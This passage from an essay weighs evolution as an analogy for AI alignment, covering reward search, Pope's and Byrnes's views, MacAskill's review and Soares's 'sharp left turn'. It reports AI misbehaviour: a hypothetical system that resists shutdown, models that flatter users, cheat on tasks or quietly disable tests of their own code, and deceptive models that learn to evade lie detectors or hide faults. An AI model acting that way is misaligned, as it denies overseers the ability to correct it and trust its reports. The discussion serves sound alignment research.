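
| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04, even though fitness does not depend directly on thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. A penalty much larger than 0.04 lowered fitness again, because the agents then valued avoiding thirst so much that they ate too rarely.

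The penalty helps because the agent starts out knowing nothing and has limited time to learn. If it is rewarded only for eating, it gets no sign of progress until it happens to drink, reach the food before thirst returns, and eat. The food is at least five moves from the water. Even an agent that walked straight there would arrive without thirst only about 59 percent of the time, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and a beginner usually takes longer. With a penalty for thirst, the agent's reward rises as soon as it drinks. In theory, Singh and colleagues' learning method would eventually find the best behaviour from a reward for eating alone, but a life of 75,000 steps was too short for agents with that reward to catch up.

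The second experiment resembles contraception more closely. The agent has to open a box and eat the food inside on the very next step, before it escapes. In one version there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does then can raise its fitness. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best for this version made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward learned to open empty boxes in the first half of their lives and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn that boxes were worth opening after the food appeared.

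Opening the boxes was a proxy goal, and the agents pursued it for 10,000 steps with no benefit to their fitness. If the food had never arrived, they would presumably have gone on opening boxes until they died. The search for a good reward had picked the one that produced the fittest agents across the lives it tested, but someone who saw only a life without food might conclude that the search had failed.

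*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used a method more like natural selection. It bred small programs by copying and altering the successful ones. It also found rewards that helped agents learn a task better than the task's own reward did.

These worlds are tiny, and Singh and colleagues tested every reward on a list, which natural selection cannot do. We can't infer from 36 squares how far human rewards should differ from fitness. But the candidates included rewards based on fitness, and other candidates did better. This supports the earlier explanation of why animals have drives and extends it to animals that learn. A designer who cares only about fitness can do better by choosing a reward that differs from it, as long as the learner is limited and the environments stay like those used in the search.

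AI developers can face the same choice. Byrnes mentions that they may reward a system for satisfying its curiosity because this helps it learn, even though curiosity is not what they ultimately want from it. Such a system could later keep exploring when its developers would prefer it to stop.

### Selection as a search over architectures

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives natural selection a smaller role, comparing it to a search over architectures (the general layouts of networks) and settings such as the size of each learning step. In such a search, a program picks a layout, trains a network from scratch, records how well it does, discards it and tries a slightly different layout.

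| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer search | Natural selection | A search over architectures and settings |
| Optimiser | Lifetime learning | Gradient descent |
| Objective | Rewards and errors of prediction | The training objective |
| Product | One person's brain | One trained network |
| Learned goals | Values acquired during life | Goals acquired during training |

Each brain takes billions of small learning steps over its lifetime, and then selection slightly changes the mix of genes in the species. Pope points out that developers instead use most of their computing power on one large training run, after tuning the set-up on smaller models. OpenAI predicted parts of the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 language model, from models that used at most a thousandth as much computing power.

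Byrnes and Pope agree that lifetime learning resembles training and that the brain's rewards resemble a training objective. They disagree about whether the gap between fitness and those rewards has a counterpart in AI. Byrnes says it corresponds to the risk that engineers will write a reward function that doesn't capture what they want. Pope says a developer could reproduce the gap only through an obviously dangerous design, which would mean creating an inner learner whose objective doesn't refer to human values, giving it vastly more optimisation power than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised.

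He is probably right that no sensible developer would copy the whole arrangement. But an objective that reflects some human wishes can still omit something important, as the coding example shows, and this can happen without a second layer of learning. The search over architectures therefore describes the mechanics of selection well, but we still have to ask what the objective leaves out.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) distinguishes the "inherent values" that natural selection gave humans from the "acquired preferences" of present AI systems. Selection never gave an AI a drive to survive, grow or reproduce, and developers have to train it to respond as people want, for example by having people rate its answers. On this account, an AI's goals are more like a person's learned values than like hunger. But the paper also describes machine learning as an automated form of selection,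 so even writers who stress the difference between evolved and trained systems may find it natural to compare selection with training.

Under Pope's correspondence, contraception illustrates almost nothing about training. An architecture search may produce learners whose values vary widely with their rewards and experiences. Developers would have reason to worry about this if they tried to set an AI's goals only by choosing its architecture and settings, but, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes, nobody is trying to do this.

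### The modern human as a fresh training run

Pope also objects to the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. He regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, because modern people learn in modern surroundings from birth and never stop learning.

Suppose an engineer trains an agent in mazes with red doors, then puts it in a maze with blue doors, and it walks to a red vase. Its learned goal has carried over badly. Now suppose the engineer instead uses the same code to train a second agent from random weights in mazes with blue doors. If the second agent behaves differently from the first, that doesn't show that either agent's goal failed to carry over, because the two learned from different data. Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans differ in this second way, so the difference between them gives no reason to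 expect AI systems to behave very differently in deployment than in training.

His objection works well for values people acquire from those around them. A man who grew up in a forager band might want to be a respected hunter, and his descendant might want to be a respected dentist. Each got his ambition from the people around him, rather than by starting with the other's ambition and misapplying it.

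It works less well for drives that are largely innate. Newborns like sweetness before they have tasted any modern food, and teenagers do not need to be taught that sex is pleasant. Their brains are new, but selection in earlier conditions produced the reward system that trains them. In the maze example, the engineer has started again with random weights but kept an old scoring rule that gives a point for touching anything red. The second agent goes to the vase because its training rewards it for doing so.

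Animals with simple behaviour fit Pope's description even worse. The male jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles had presumably learned little about females during their lives. They applied an inherited response to an object their ancestors had never met, which is much more like deploying an old system in a new setting than training a new one. Gull chicks are an intermediate case, because they inherit their pecking but soon adjust it.

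The arrival of the pill provides another test, because many of its first users were already adults. A woman who was 35 in 1960 had learned most of her values before any such pill was on sale. When she decided to take it, it had not yet given her any reward that could have taught her to like it, so she was applying existing values to a new option. Her decision looks like a trained model's behavior in deployment, even though Pope can fairly answer that she was still learning every day.

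If lifetime learning corresponds to AI training, contraception is poor evidence of a failure of inner alignment. A woman who took the pill already wanted sex, and perhaps a small family, and she recognised at once that the pill would give her both. Her learned goals carried over very well to the new situation, but the older connection between those goals and the number of her descendants carried over badly.

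So Pope's objection refutes the claim that modern adults are systems trained in an old environment whose learned goals went wrong in a new one. But a gap between fitness and human motives remains. For innate drives, the gap is in the rewards that train each new brain, and Pope says that inclusive fitness is not part of the brain's training objective.

### How far contraception is a failure of outer alignment

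Contraceptive sex is better described as an outer alignment problem if AI training corresponds to lifetime learning, and as an inner alignment problem if it corresponds to natural selection. The facts about the couple and the implant are the same either way. Byrnes warns readers about these two uses of the terms, which he thinks have a lot in common.

The term "outer misalignment" fits humans imperfectly, because applying it to them means treating inclusive fitness as if a designer had wanted it. This is harmless as long as the comparison only concerns how a reward can differ from the result that led selection to favour it.

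The label also fits contraceptive sex better than small families. The wish for a small family probably mixes innate rewards, such as pleasure in seeing a child do well, with learned beliefs about schools, careers and what other families do. Nobody has written down the brain's reward function to compare it with an adult's values, so we can't say how much of the fall in births comes from the outer gap and how much from the inner one.

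*The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that humans have more inner alignment with evolution than outer, because many people sincerely want there to be future people like themselves but spend hours on things that serve none of their considered goals, such as watching short videos. It seems to use "inner" for the goals people hold and "outer" for what they actually do, which is not the distinction Byrnes makes.

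Whether selection or lifetime learning counts as training affects what the human example can support. Yudkowsky uses humans as an example of training that failed to instil its objective, which works only if selection is the training. If lifetime learning is the training, no human brain ever had inclusive fitness as its objective, so contraception can't show a brain failing to adopt it. Instead, it shows that a learner can faithfully pursue rewards that leave out the result its designer would have wanted, as the maze agent does when it reaches every door and ends up in a cupboard. Solving inner alignment completely would not fix that problem. For a developer worried mainly about inner failures, people who refuse heroin would be a more useful example than people who use condoms.

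## How training by engineers differs from natural selection

People who train an AI system can look at the result and change it, and natural selection has nobody in that position. The philosopher William MacAskill made much of this in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks evolution is a fine way to give lay readers the gist of training, or to explain that a system in new situations does not automatically do what its training rewarded. But he thinks it gives a poor sense of how hard alignment is, because the engineers have several advantages:

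- Developers try to get good behaviour in situations outside the training data. Selection was not trying to do anything.
- They can watch an AI in a very wide range of environments, including some they have picked to make it fail.
- They can shape one mind in detail throughout training, whereas selection picked among randomly varying genomes.
- They can use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what happens inside a network.
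- They can train away a general desire to replicate or gain power, which selection strongly rewarded.

Defenders of the argument from evolution mostly accept that these differences exist. The dispute is about how much each one helps.

### Choosing the training situations

Humans evolved in an environment without condoms, but engineers can include situations in training where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the intended goal. In the maze example, they can paint the doors in random colours and add some red vases. Heading for red objects then earns less reward than heading for doors, so training changes the agent.

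Engineers can vary the features that happen to accompany a goal in training, which takes little work once somebody has thought of it. Suppose an agent is trained to find doors in mazes, and twenty incidental features always accompany the doors, such as their colour, height and the wall they are on. The agent might have learned to look for any combination of these features, which makes about a million possibilities. The engineers only have to vary the twenty features independently, which doesn't require a million mazes. But they can't deliberately vary a feature that nobody has noticed.

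Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees that foresight is an important advantage, but doubts that developers will have enough of it. He imagines a person who exists as a computer program and has edited herself to want only to work as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training bears on how to treat such a being, just as nothing in prehistory prepared people for condoms. He also sees little sign that the companies building advanced AI are trying hard to prepare their systems for new technologies.

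Training away a desire for power takes foresight too. Harms pointed out that a system is more likely to fail at most tasks if it loses computing time or access to its tools, so ordinary training may reward holding on to resources even if nobody intends it. Training can also only punish what a system does, and he doubted that companies had put many simulated takeovers into their training data.

### Tests designed to cause failures

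Selection removes a harmful trait only after animals have met the conditions in which it does harm, whereas developers can look for those conditions in advance. In adversarial testing, people or other AI systems search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers then train the model on those inputs.

Passing every test gives limited assurance that a model will not fail in use. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 10,000 such tests, the limit is about three failures per 10,000 uses, or 30,000 failures a day if people ask the model a hundred million questions a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of later use.

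Testers can hardly observe how an AI would behave once it could act without human permission, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. Some defenders of the evolution analogy expect that an AI's options would then expand, as humans' did when they went from a world that gave them few choices to one they could largely remake. A king who suspects a general has a similar problem. He could give the general one battalion and see what he does, but a disloyal general would wait until he commanded the whole army. The king could also stage a false opportunity for a coup, but the general might recognise the trick. Harms makes the same point about AI systems, which he expects to become harder to fool as they get smarter.

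However, this objection applies only to systems that already have a goal to hide and can reason about being tested. A maze agent cannot reason about being tested, and neither can a large model early in its training. Developers may therefore be able to find a bad goal before the system can conceal it.

### Adjusting weights and selecting genomes

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so harmful gene variants can spread along with helpful ones carried by the same organism.

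A program with two weights shows the difference. Let its loss be

$$(w_1-3)^2+(w_2+1)^2$$

and let the weights start at 1 and 0, where the loss is 5. The slopes are −4 and 2, so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 1.4 and −0.2, and the loss falls to 3.2. A random mutation might instead add 0.4 to both weights. The change to $w_1$ helps and the change to $w_2$ does harm, but the loss still falls, to 4.52, so selection would favour the mutant with both changes. Sexual reproduction can later separate the good change from the bad one by shuffling genes, but this takes generations.

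The advantage of gradient descent over random changes grows with the number of weights. In a network with $n$ weights, a random change typically has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in the direction that gradient descent would take. For a billion weights, that is about one part in 32,000.

Gradient descent is far better than random mutation at improving a score, but that helps with alignment only if good goals score higher than bad ones. In the red-door mazes, seeking red and seeking doors score the same, so training does not change a network that seeks red perfectly. Which of the two goals training produces depends on what a network learns most easily. Researchers have evidence that training favours simple functions, which makes very complicated goals less likely. But this could also favour the red-seeker, because seeking red objects may be simpler than seeking doors.

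The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has argued that an AI has no counterpart to the human liking for sex, because training optimises it directly for some aim. Harms replies with a list of candidates, including being polite, ending answers with a question and telling people what they want to hear. All of these correlated with good scores in training, and a system that wanted any of them for its own sake could cause trouble. But some may only be habits. A model that often ends with a question has a drive to do so only if it would also make an effort to create chances to ask one.

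Bentham's Bulldog also objects that selection favoured fitness, not organisms that believed fitness mattered. Harms answers that reinforcement learning is similar, because the reward depends on what the agent does, not what it believes. In conversation, Bentham's Bulldog said he meant the people who check whether the trained system really has the right goals.

### The information in a genome and in a network

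A human genome is far too small to describe an adult's brain. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which can be recorded in two bits because there are only four possible letters. Selection does not maintain most of them. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands et al., 2014) estimated the share it does maintain from how slowly different stretches of DNA change. For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights.

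| | Number of units | Bits per unit | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3.1 billion letters | 2 | 0.78 gigabytes |
| The part selection maintains | about 250 million letters | 2 | 0.06 gigabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion weights | 16 | 810 gigabytes |

The model takes up about a thousand times as much storage as the whole genome and nearly 13,000 times as much as the part that selection maintains. These ratios overstate the difference in useful information, because engineers can often store weights in 4 bits with little loss. At 4 bits per weight, the model would still be about 260 times as large as the whole genome.

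A brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore cannot set each connection individually, as training sets a network's weights. This meant selection could not write a detailed goal into an adult's brain, but nothing comparable prevents gradient descent from producing a network that represents human wishes in great detail. Pope similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that modern AI systems, unlike our ancestors, are exposed to the intended values directly during training and so will understand them.

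Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion. He considers gradient descent blunter than selection and expects it to be even worse at instilling a goal. One reason is that a tight limit on size favours simple solutions, just as a student allowed one page of notes in an exam has to write down principles and leave out most examples. A network with 810 gigabytes has room for many special cases and stray preferences. Pope is not convinced, and stresses that selection could influence the human learning process only through the genome.

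A large network has the capacity to represent accurately what people want, but also to hold goals nobody asked for, so network size can't settle this disagreement. A system can also understand a goal without adopting it. Biologists who use contraception, for example, understand that natural selection favors leaving more offspring, but they haven't made that their own goal.

### Partial views inside a network

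Interpretability researchers can record every number in a network while it runs, whereas natural selection involves no inspection of brains. Researchers might, for example, have a model read thousands of true and false statements and look for a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building a lie detector by rewarding some models for deceiving people and then studying those models' internal activity.

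Harms thinks this underestimates the difficulty, and cites a prediction market that gave a 21 percent chance that researchers would fully interpret GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by 2028. But a detector can be useful without a full interpretation of the model, just as a doctor can use a blood test for a disease nobody fully understands.

How developers respond to the detector matters at least as much. Suppose 10 of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector catches 9 of them with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 9, only one of the remaining 91 is deceptive. If they retrain each of the 9 until the alarm stops, some may become honest while others may only learn to avoid detection, and the developers can't use the detector to tell them apart. Harms is referring to this second case when he warns that more training may only make a problem look solved.

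### Fixed and shifting objectives

What selection favours can change, as it did for the poison-making bacteria. Some training objectives shift in a similar way and others do not.

When a language model learns to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text, its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of words or word fragments and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. The same weights always get the same loss on the same text. Rewards for correct answers to a fixed set of mathematics problems are similarly stable. Rewards based on human ratings can change, because developers often collect new ratings as the model improves and use them to update the program that issues the rewards.

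The largest shifts occur in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Against an opponent who plays rock 60 percent of the time and the other two 20 percent each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.4 points per round. If the opponent learns to play scissors 60 percent of the time and rock only 20, the same strategy loses an average of 0.4 points per round, and the best reply becomes rock, although the rules are the same.

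In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek under a scoring rule that stayed the same throughout. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then found a way to ride on top of boxes, which surprised the researchers.

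Training of this kind is harder to predict, and in that respect it is more like natural selection. But developers can limit the shifts. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, against a league that included its earlier versions, so a strategy also had to work against old opponents. A fixed objective makes training easier to monitor, but it does not by itself determine the system's goals, as in the red-door mazes, where the rewards were also fixed.

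### What the book uses evolution to show

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, objected that MacAskill had criticised an argument Yudkowsky and Soares do not make. He reads their chapter as follows:

1. Evolution, together with examples from AI, shows that the link between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood, even within a single training run.
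2. Some of these complications are hard to detect, and some are hard to repair.
3. Some appear only after an AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning, has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or has built other AIs.
4. It is therefore unrealistic to expect anyone to remove all the complications with anything like present knowledge.

On this reading, evolution supports only the first step. MacAskill's list is relevant to the second, because testing and interpretability can detect faults and fine-grained training can repair them. Gillen thinks the strange behaviour of existing language models shows that neither detection nor repair works well enough yet. He also objects that MacAskill ignores the third step, which the conclusion depends on. The book grants that if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution, the danger would come only from fools.

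A commenter answered that MacAskill's points can also apply to a single training process, and that very few readers would think the book discusses only what happens when gradient descent runs on a set of training data. In practice, developers inspect intermediate results and make adjustments, and the commenter could not recall the book carefully explaining how its argument extends to this kind of training. Gillen clarified that by a single run he meant training without such human intervention. He thought a general reader could work out the rest, given that faults are hard to spot and repairs often fail in new situations. Another participant thought a critic may fairly summarise an argument by its main part if the supporting premises seem weak.

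Gillen's version is a better argument than an inference from evolution alone, but it also relies less on evolution. Nobody was trying to detect or repair faults in human drives while selection shaped them, so we can't learn from the human case how well people would do either.

Reviewers of the book disagree about how well developers have fixed faults in their models. In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) discusses "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. She argues that developers have since dealt with this problem reasonably well, because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility had become extremely rare. Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that hostility is only one kind of fault, and that models still encouraged delusions in some users and quietly disabled tests of their own code.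 A commenter on his reply added that companies had known before release that some models cheated on tasks, but still could not fix this in time. Collier thought the companies could have fixed it if they had made it a priority.

### Animal breeding as an intermediate case

Selective breeding changes inherited traits over generations, as natural selection does, but breeders aim for a particular result. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as the closer comparison for AI training, because breeders decide which environments their animals meet, much as developers decide which text a model reads. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also suggested this comparison. He thinks that if humans were bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that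 the breeding might fail only at abilities far beyond ours.

An experiment on foxes gives this some support. From 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes in Siberia, choosing parents by how tamely they behaved towards people. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that 18 percent of the pups in the tenth generation eagerly sought human contact, and 35 percent in the twentieth. So breeders can select for a disposition by selecting for behaviour, at least in an animal that doesn't know why it is being tested.

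Breeders can also choose a bad measure. Imagine cages of nine hens, in which a peaceful hen lays 220 eggs a year if the others are peaceful too. Each bully lays 30 more but reduces every other hen's output by 10. In a cage with one bully, she lays 250 eggs and the others lay 210 each, so a breeder who picks the best layer will pick her. But a cage of nine bullies produces only 170 eggs per hen. A breeder who compares whole cages instead will pick the peaceful one, which produces 1,980 eggs compared with 1,530 from the cage of bullies.

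Muir (1996), in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, tried the second method by keeping hens with the same father together in a cage and selecting or rejecting them as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the third, and yearly eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 over the experiment. His unselected control hens lived in single cages, so the experiment did not directly compare the two methods. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, in *Evolution for Everyone* (2007), describes a photograph Muir showed of nine hens from a line bred by individual laying. Only three were left, nearly featherless, after killing the other six. One photograph is weak evidence of how often this happened, but it fits the explanation that the best individual layers did well partly by harming their neighbours.

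To fix the measure, Muir had to know that the harm fell on the other hens in the cage, and to measure at a level where it would show. He didn't need to know anything about the hens' brains. An AI developer who rewards each answer for pleasing the user can make the same kind of mistake as a breeder who picks the best egg-layer. Harms cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became notably flattering, as an example of training on human approval.

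In dairy cattle, the harm took longer to appear. For decades many breeders chose bulls mainly by how much milk their daughters gave, and genes that raise milk yield tend to reduce fertility. According to the animal scientist W. R. Butler, the share of cows in New York State that conceived at the first insemination fell from about two thirds in the early 1950s to about 40 percent in the late 1990s. Larger herds and changes in feeding probably also contributed to the decline.

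The repair was to add fertility to the index by which breeders rank bulls. A simple index is

$$I = Y + kF$$

where $Y$ is the extra milk a bull's daughters give, $F$ is the change in their pregnancy rate, and $k$ is the value the breeder puts on fertility. Suppose one bull's daughters give 600 kilograms more milk but have a pregnancy rate 3 points lower, and another's give 450 kilograms more with no loss of fertility. With $k=0$, the first bull wins. If a point of fertility is worth 60 kilograms of milk, he scores 420 and loses to the second bull's 450.

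The United States Department of Agriculture added daughters' pregnancy rate to its main index in 2003. The genetic decline in fertility stopped around then, and fertility later improved, especially once breeders could estimate it from a calf's DNA. Norwegian breeders had included fertility since the 1970s and largely avoided the problem. The American case shows that people can repair a bad objective after using it for decades, but farmers could see and count the fault, and the cows did nothing to hide it or resist the change. AI developers can work much faster because they do not have to wait years for each new generation, but they may not be able to rely on faults being easy to see, or on AI systems not hiding them or resisting correction.

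A member of MIRI's staff offered a different reply to the breeding comparison. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt cannot easily tell orange from green, so the deer never exerted selection pressure against that colour. Developers may likewise select hard for everything they can see and leave a system free to vary in ways they cannot. Dogs vary within fairly narrow limits because breeders start with an animal they already know, but an AI system might vary far more. A critic replied that developers can also specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English.

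Many pugs and bulldogs struggle to breathe because of their flat faces. Breeders have long known this and could breed dogs with longer muzzles, but many buyers like the flat faces.

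## Why human culture changed faster than genes could follow

Breeders can estimate how much one generation of selection will change a flock or herd. The same calculation, applied to human family size, shows why natural selection has not yet closed the gap that contraception opened between sexual desire and reproduction.

### The breeder's equation

The estimate uses the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

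The response, $R$, is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential, $S$, is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. If a flock of sheep averages 60 kilograms, the breeder picks parents that average 70, and heritability is 0.3, the lambs should grow to an average of 63.

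People with large families supply more of the next human generation, even though nobody picks the parents. Suppose ten women have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5 children, an average of 1.8. If each of the 18 children reports how many children their mother had, the average is 2.9, because five of them come from the largest family and none from the childless women. The difference between the two averages, called the selection differential, is about 1.1. If family size has a heritability of 0.3 and nothing else changes, the next generation should average about 0.3 more children, or 2.1.

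Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, applied this equation to countries whose birth rates had already fallen. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that counts follow when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If $i$ is the number of children in a family and $f$ is its average, the selection differential is then

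$$\frac{\operatorname{E}(i^2)}{f} - f = \frac{f+f^2}{f} - f = 1$$

whatever the average is. Published estimates of heritability mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The middle value, 0.3, gives a rise of 0.3 children per generation.

This is fast for evolution but slow compared with the recent fall in fertility. Worldwide, births per woman have fallen by about 2.8 since the 1960s. Reversing that at 0.3 per generation would take more than nine generations, or about 280 years if a generation lasts thirty. Little more than two generations have passed since the pill went on sale in 1960, enough time for selection to raise fertility by about 0.7 children per woman if everything else had stayed the same.

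### Why family size became heritable

Before birth rates fell, genes seem to have made little difference to how many children people had. Collins and Page explain that selection removes genetic variation in traits closely tied to reproduction, because variants that reduce reproduction disappear. A new environment can make other genetic differences matter. When sex usually led to pregnancy, a woman who longed for children and one who was indifferent to them might have had families of similar size. With reliable contraception, their different wishes lead to different numbers of children.

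Danish twins provide some evidence of this change. Collins and Page report that the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before Danish birth rates began to fall and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. In another Danish sample, people with at least four siblings made up 8.8 percent of those born in 1968 and 1969 but had 15.1 percent of that group's children by the end of 1994.

Children from large families can also go on to have large families because they copy their parents. Twin studies try to separate this influence from that of genes by comparing identical twins with other twins, and in low-fertility populations they have generally found larger effects from genes than from shared upbringing. But heritability describes one population at one time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences,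 the link between parents' and children's family size weakened by about half between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s. Most studies in other rich countries found a stable or growing link. If the French pattern spread, the estimated rise of 0.3 children per generation would be too high.

### Whether birth rates will rise again

Collins and Page added heritable fertility to the United Nations' population model, which otherwise assumes that fertility in low-fertility countries fluctuates around a long-term average. The projections from the two versions differ considerably by the end of the century.

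| Median projection | UN model | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

According to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, world fertility in Collins and Page's model starts to rise again around 2060. The projection assumes that no new way of life or change in circumstances will push births down further. Collins and Page admit that this may be wrong, since robots, new medical technology and very attractive virtual reality could affect fertility.

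*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how culture affects fertility. People in the model get a preference for a large or small family from their parents, but they can adopt a way of life only if they have seen someone live it. At first most people would prefer a small family but have no example to follow, so fertility stays high. Once a low-fertility way of life appears, it spreads quickly. The minority who prefer large families then have more children, who tend to share the preference, and average fertility recovers.

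*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* points out that the model starts with 80 percent of people preferring low fertility. It adds that fertility will eventually recover unless people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families, and each one attracts some of those whose parents resisted the last. A steady supply of such inventions is plausible, since the last two centuries produced many candidates, including paid work for women, longer schooling and better contraceptives.

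Even without new inventions, a recovery is not certain. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical population with two types of women. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. About 80 percent of high-fertility women's daughters keep their mother's type, as do 75 percent of low-fertility women's daughters. So 100 high-fertility women have 120 daughters, but only 96 of those daughters are high-fertility. Some daughters of low-fertility women become high-fertility, but too few to make up the loss. In the long run, about three quarters of the women are high-fertility, and the population still shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation.

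Arenberg and colleagues also object that in the model with heritable fertility, birth rates rise continuously once a country has completed its fertility decline, whereas birth rates in rich countries mostly haven't risen over the past half century. Fertility has also been falling within high-fertility groups. It fell in 46 of the 48 mainly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, education and type of settlement. Religious American women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and the fall was about the same among other women.

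More recent modelling again points to growth, but for a different reason. Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, who find that groups with many children and few members who leave, especially religious communities, become a larger share of the population until the total grows. In their model, parents pass on a culture, so the recovery would not require genetic change. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, one of the two researchers behind the heritable-fertility projection called it a fair question whether fertility will climb back above replacement, and wanted more research on how culture and heredity interact.

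The equation therefore reliably predicts the direction of genetic selection, as long as heritability stays above zero, but it predicts birth rates poorly because a cultural change can easily cancel an effect of 0.3 children per generation.

### Whether humans have escaped selection

Natural selection still acts on humans despite medicine and contraception. It needs only heritable differences that affect how many descendants people leave, and the twin studies suggest that low-fertility societies have more of these differences than high-fertility ones did, at least in the number of children people have. Collins and Page cite research that found selection in modern populations on the ages at which women start to menstruate, have their first child and reach menopause.

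Selection can also weaken in one respect while it continues in another. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, think fertility fell too quickly for selection in any particular direction to have changed the biology of reproduction. But they argue that a buildup of harmful mutations is already reducing people's physical ability to have children. Such mutations arise in every generation, and selection normally removes some of them because their carriers leave fewer descendants. When nearly all children survive and most couples want only one or two, people with a mutation that makes conception slightly harder may still have as many children as they otherwise would, so the mutation stays in the population. Henneberg and Rühli say this is no longer just a hypothesis, but later parenthood or worse health could also cause a trend in conception rates,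 so their claim needs genetic evidence that separates these causes.

Selection could raise birth rates without making anyone want inclusive fitness. It could favor a stronger desire for babies or, if genes influence it, carelessness about taking the pill. Even if family sizes returned to their 1960 levels, humans might still not pursue fitness. The argument from evolution therefore doesn't require that humans have permanently escaped selection. Some writers on AI care more about how far people's options changed before selection could respond.

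### Abilities that spread faster than goals

Soares bases his forecast of a "sharp left turn" on this difference in speed. Humans reached the moon without many generations of selection for better rocket engineers, because general reasoning carried over from older problems. Machines soon let people beat every other animal in speed, altitude and the weight they can carry, but nothing moved human goals towards genetic fitness at the same rate.

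He describes an imaginary company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue the goals operators describe to them. They let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far from its training. The training that stopped it from underestimating the chance of bad outcomes still works, because accurate beliefs help with any task, but it no longer accepts being switched off, because that would prevent it from achieving its goals.

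Yudkowsky gives a reason for the asymmetry in a passage that Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) quotes. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back". A goal that matched the training objective on every training case gets no such correction when it later diverges from that objective.

Soares forecasts that AI ability will jump suddenly across many fields, and that alignment will fail when it does. Either claim could be true without the other. He thinks most of the advance evidence is already in, so he concedes that people who doubt the forecast may keep doubting it until it is too late. Good answers to moral questions from an AI would not reassure him. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, he says, but this doesn't make a cleverer chimp more likely to give up hunger for the sake of its genes. He says he might change his mind if AI systems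 passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, or if researchers came to understand intelligence much better. But he does not specify the thresholds, which makes the forecast hard to test.

### Pope's calculation

Pope accepts that human abilities jumped, and offers an explanation that would not apply to AI. A brain learns far faster than selection changes genes, but in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Culture let people pass some of what they had learned on to later generations.

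He makes a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose a brain changes in response to experience only twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

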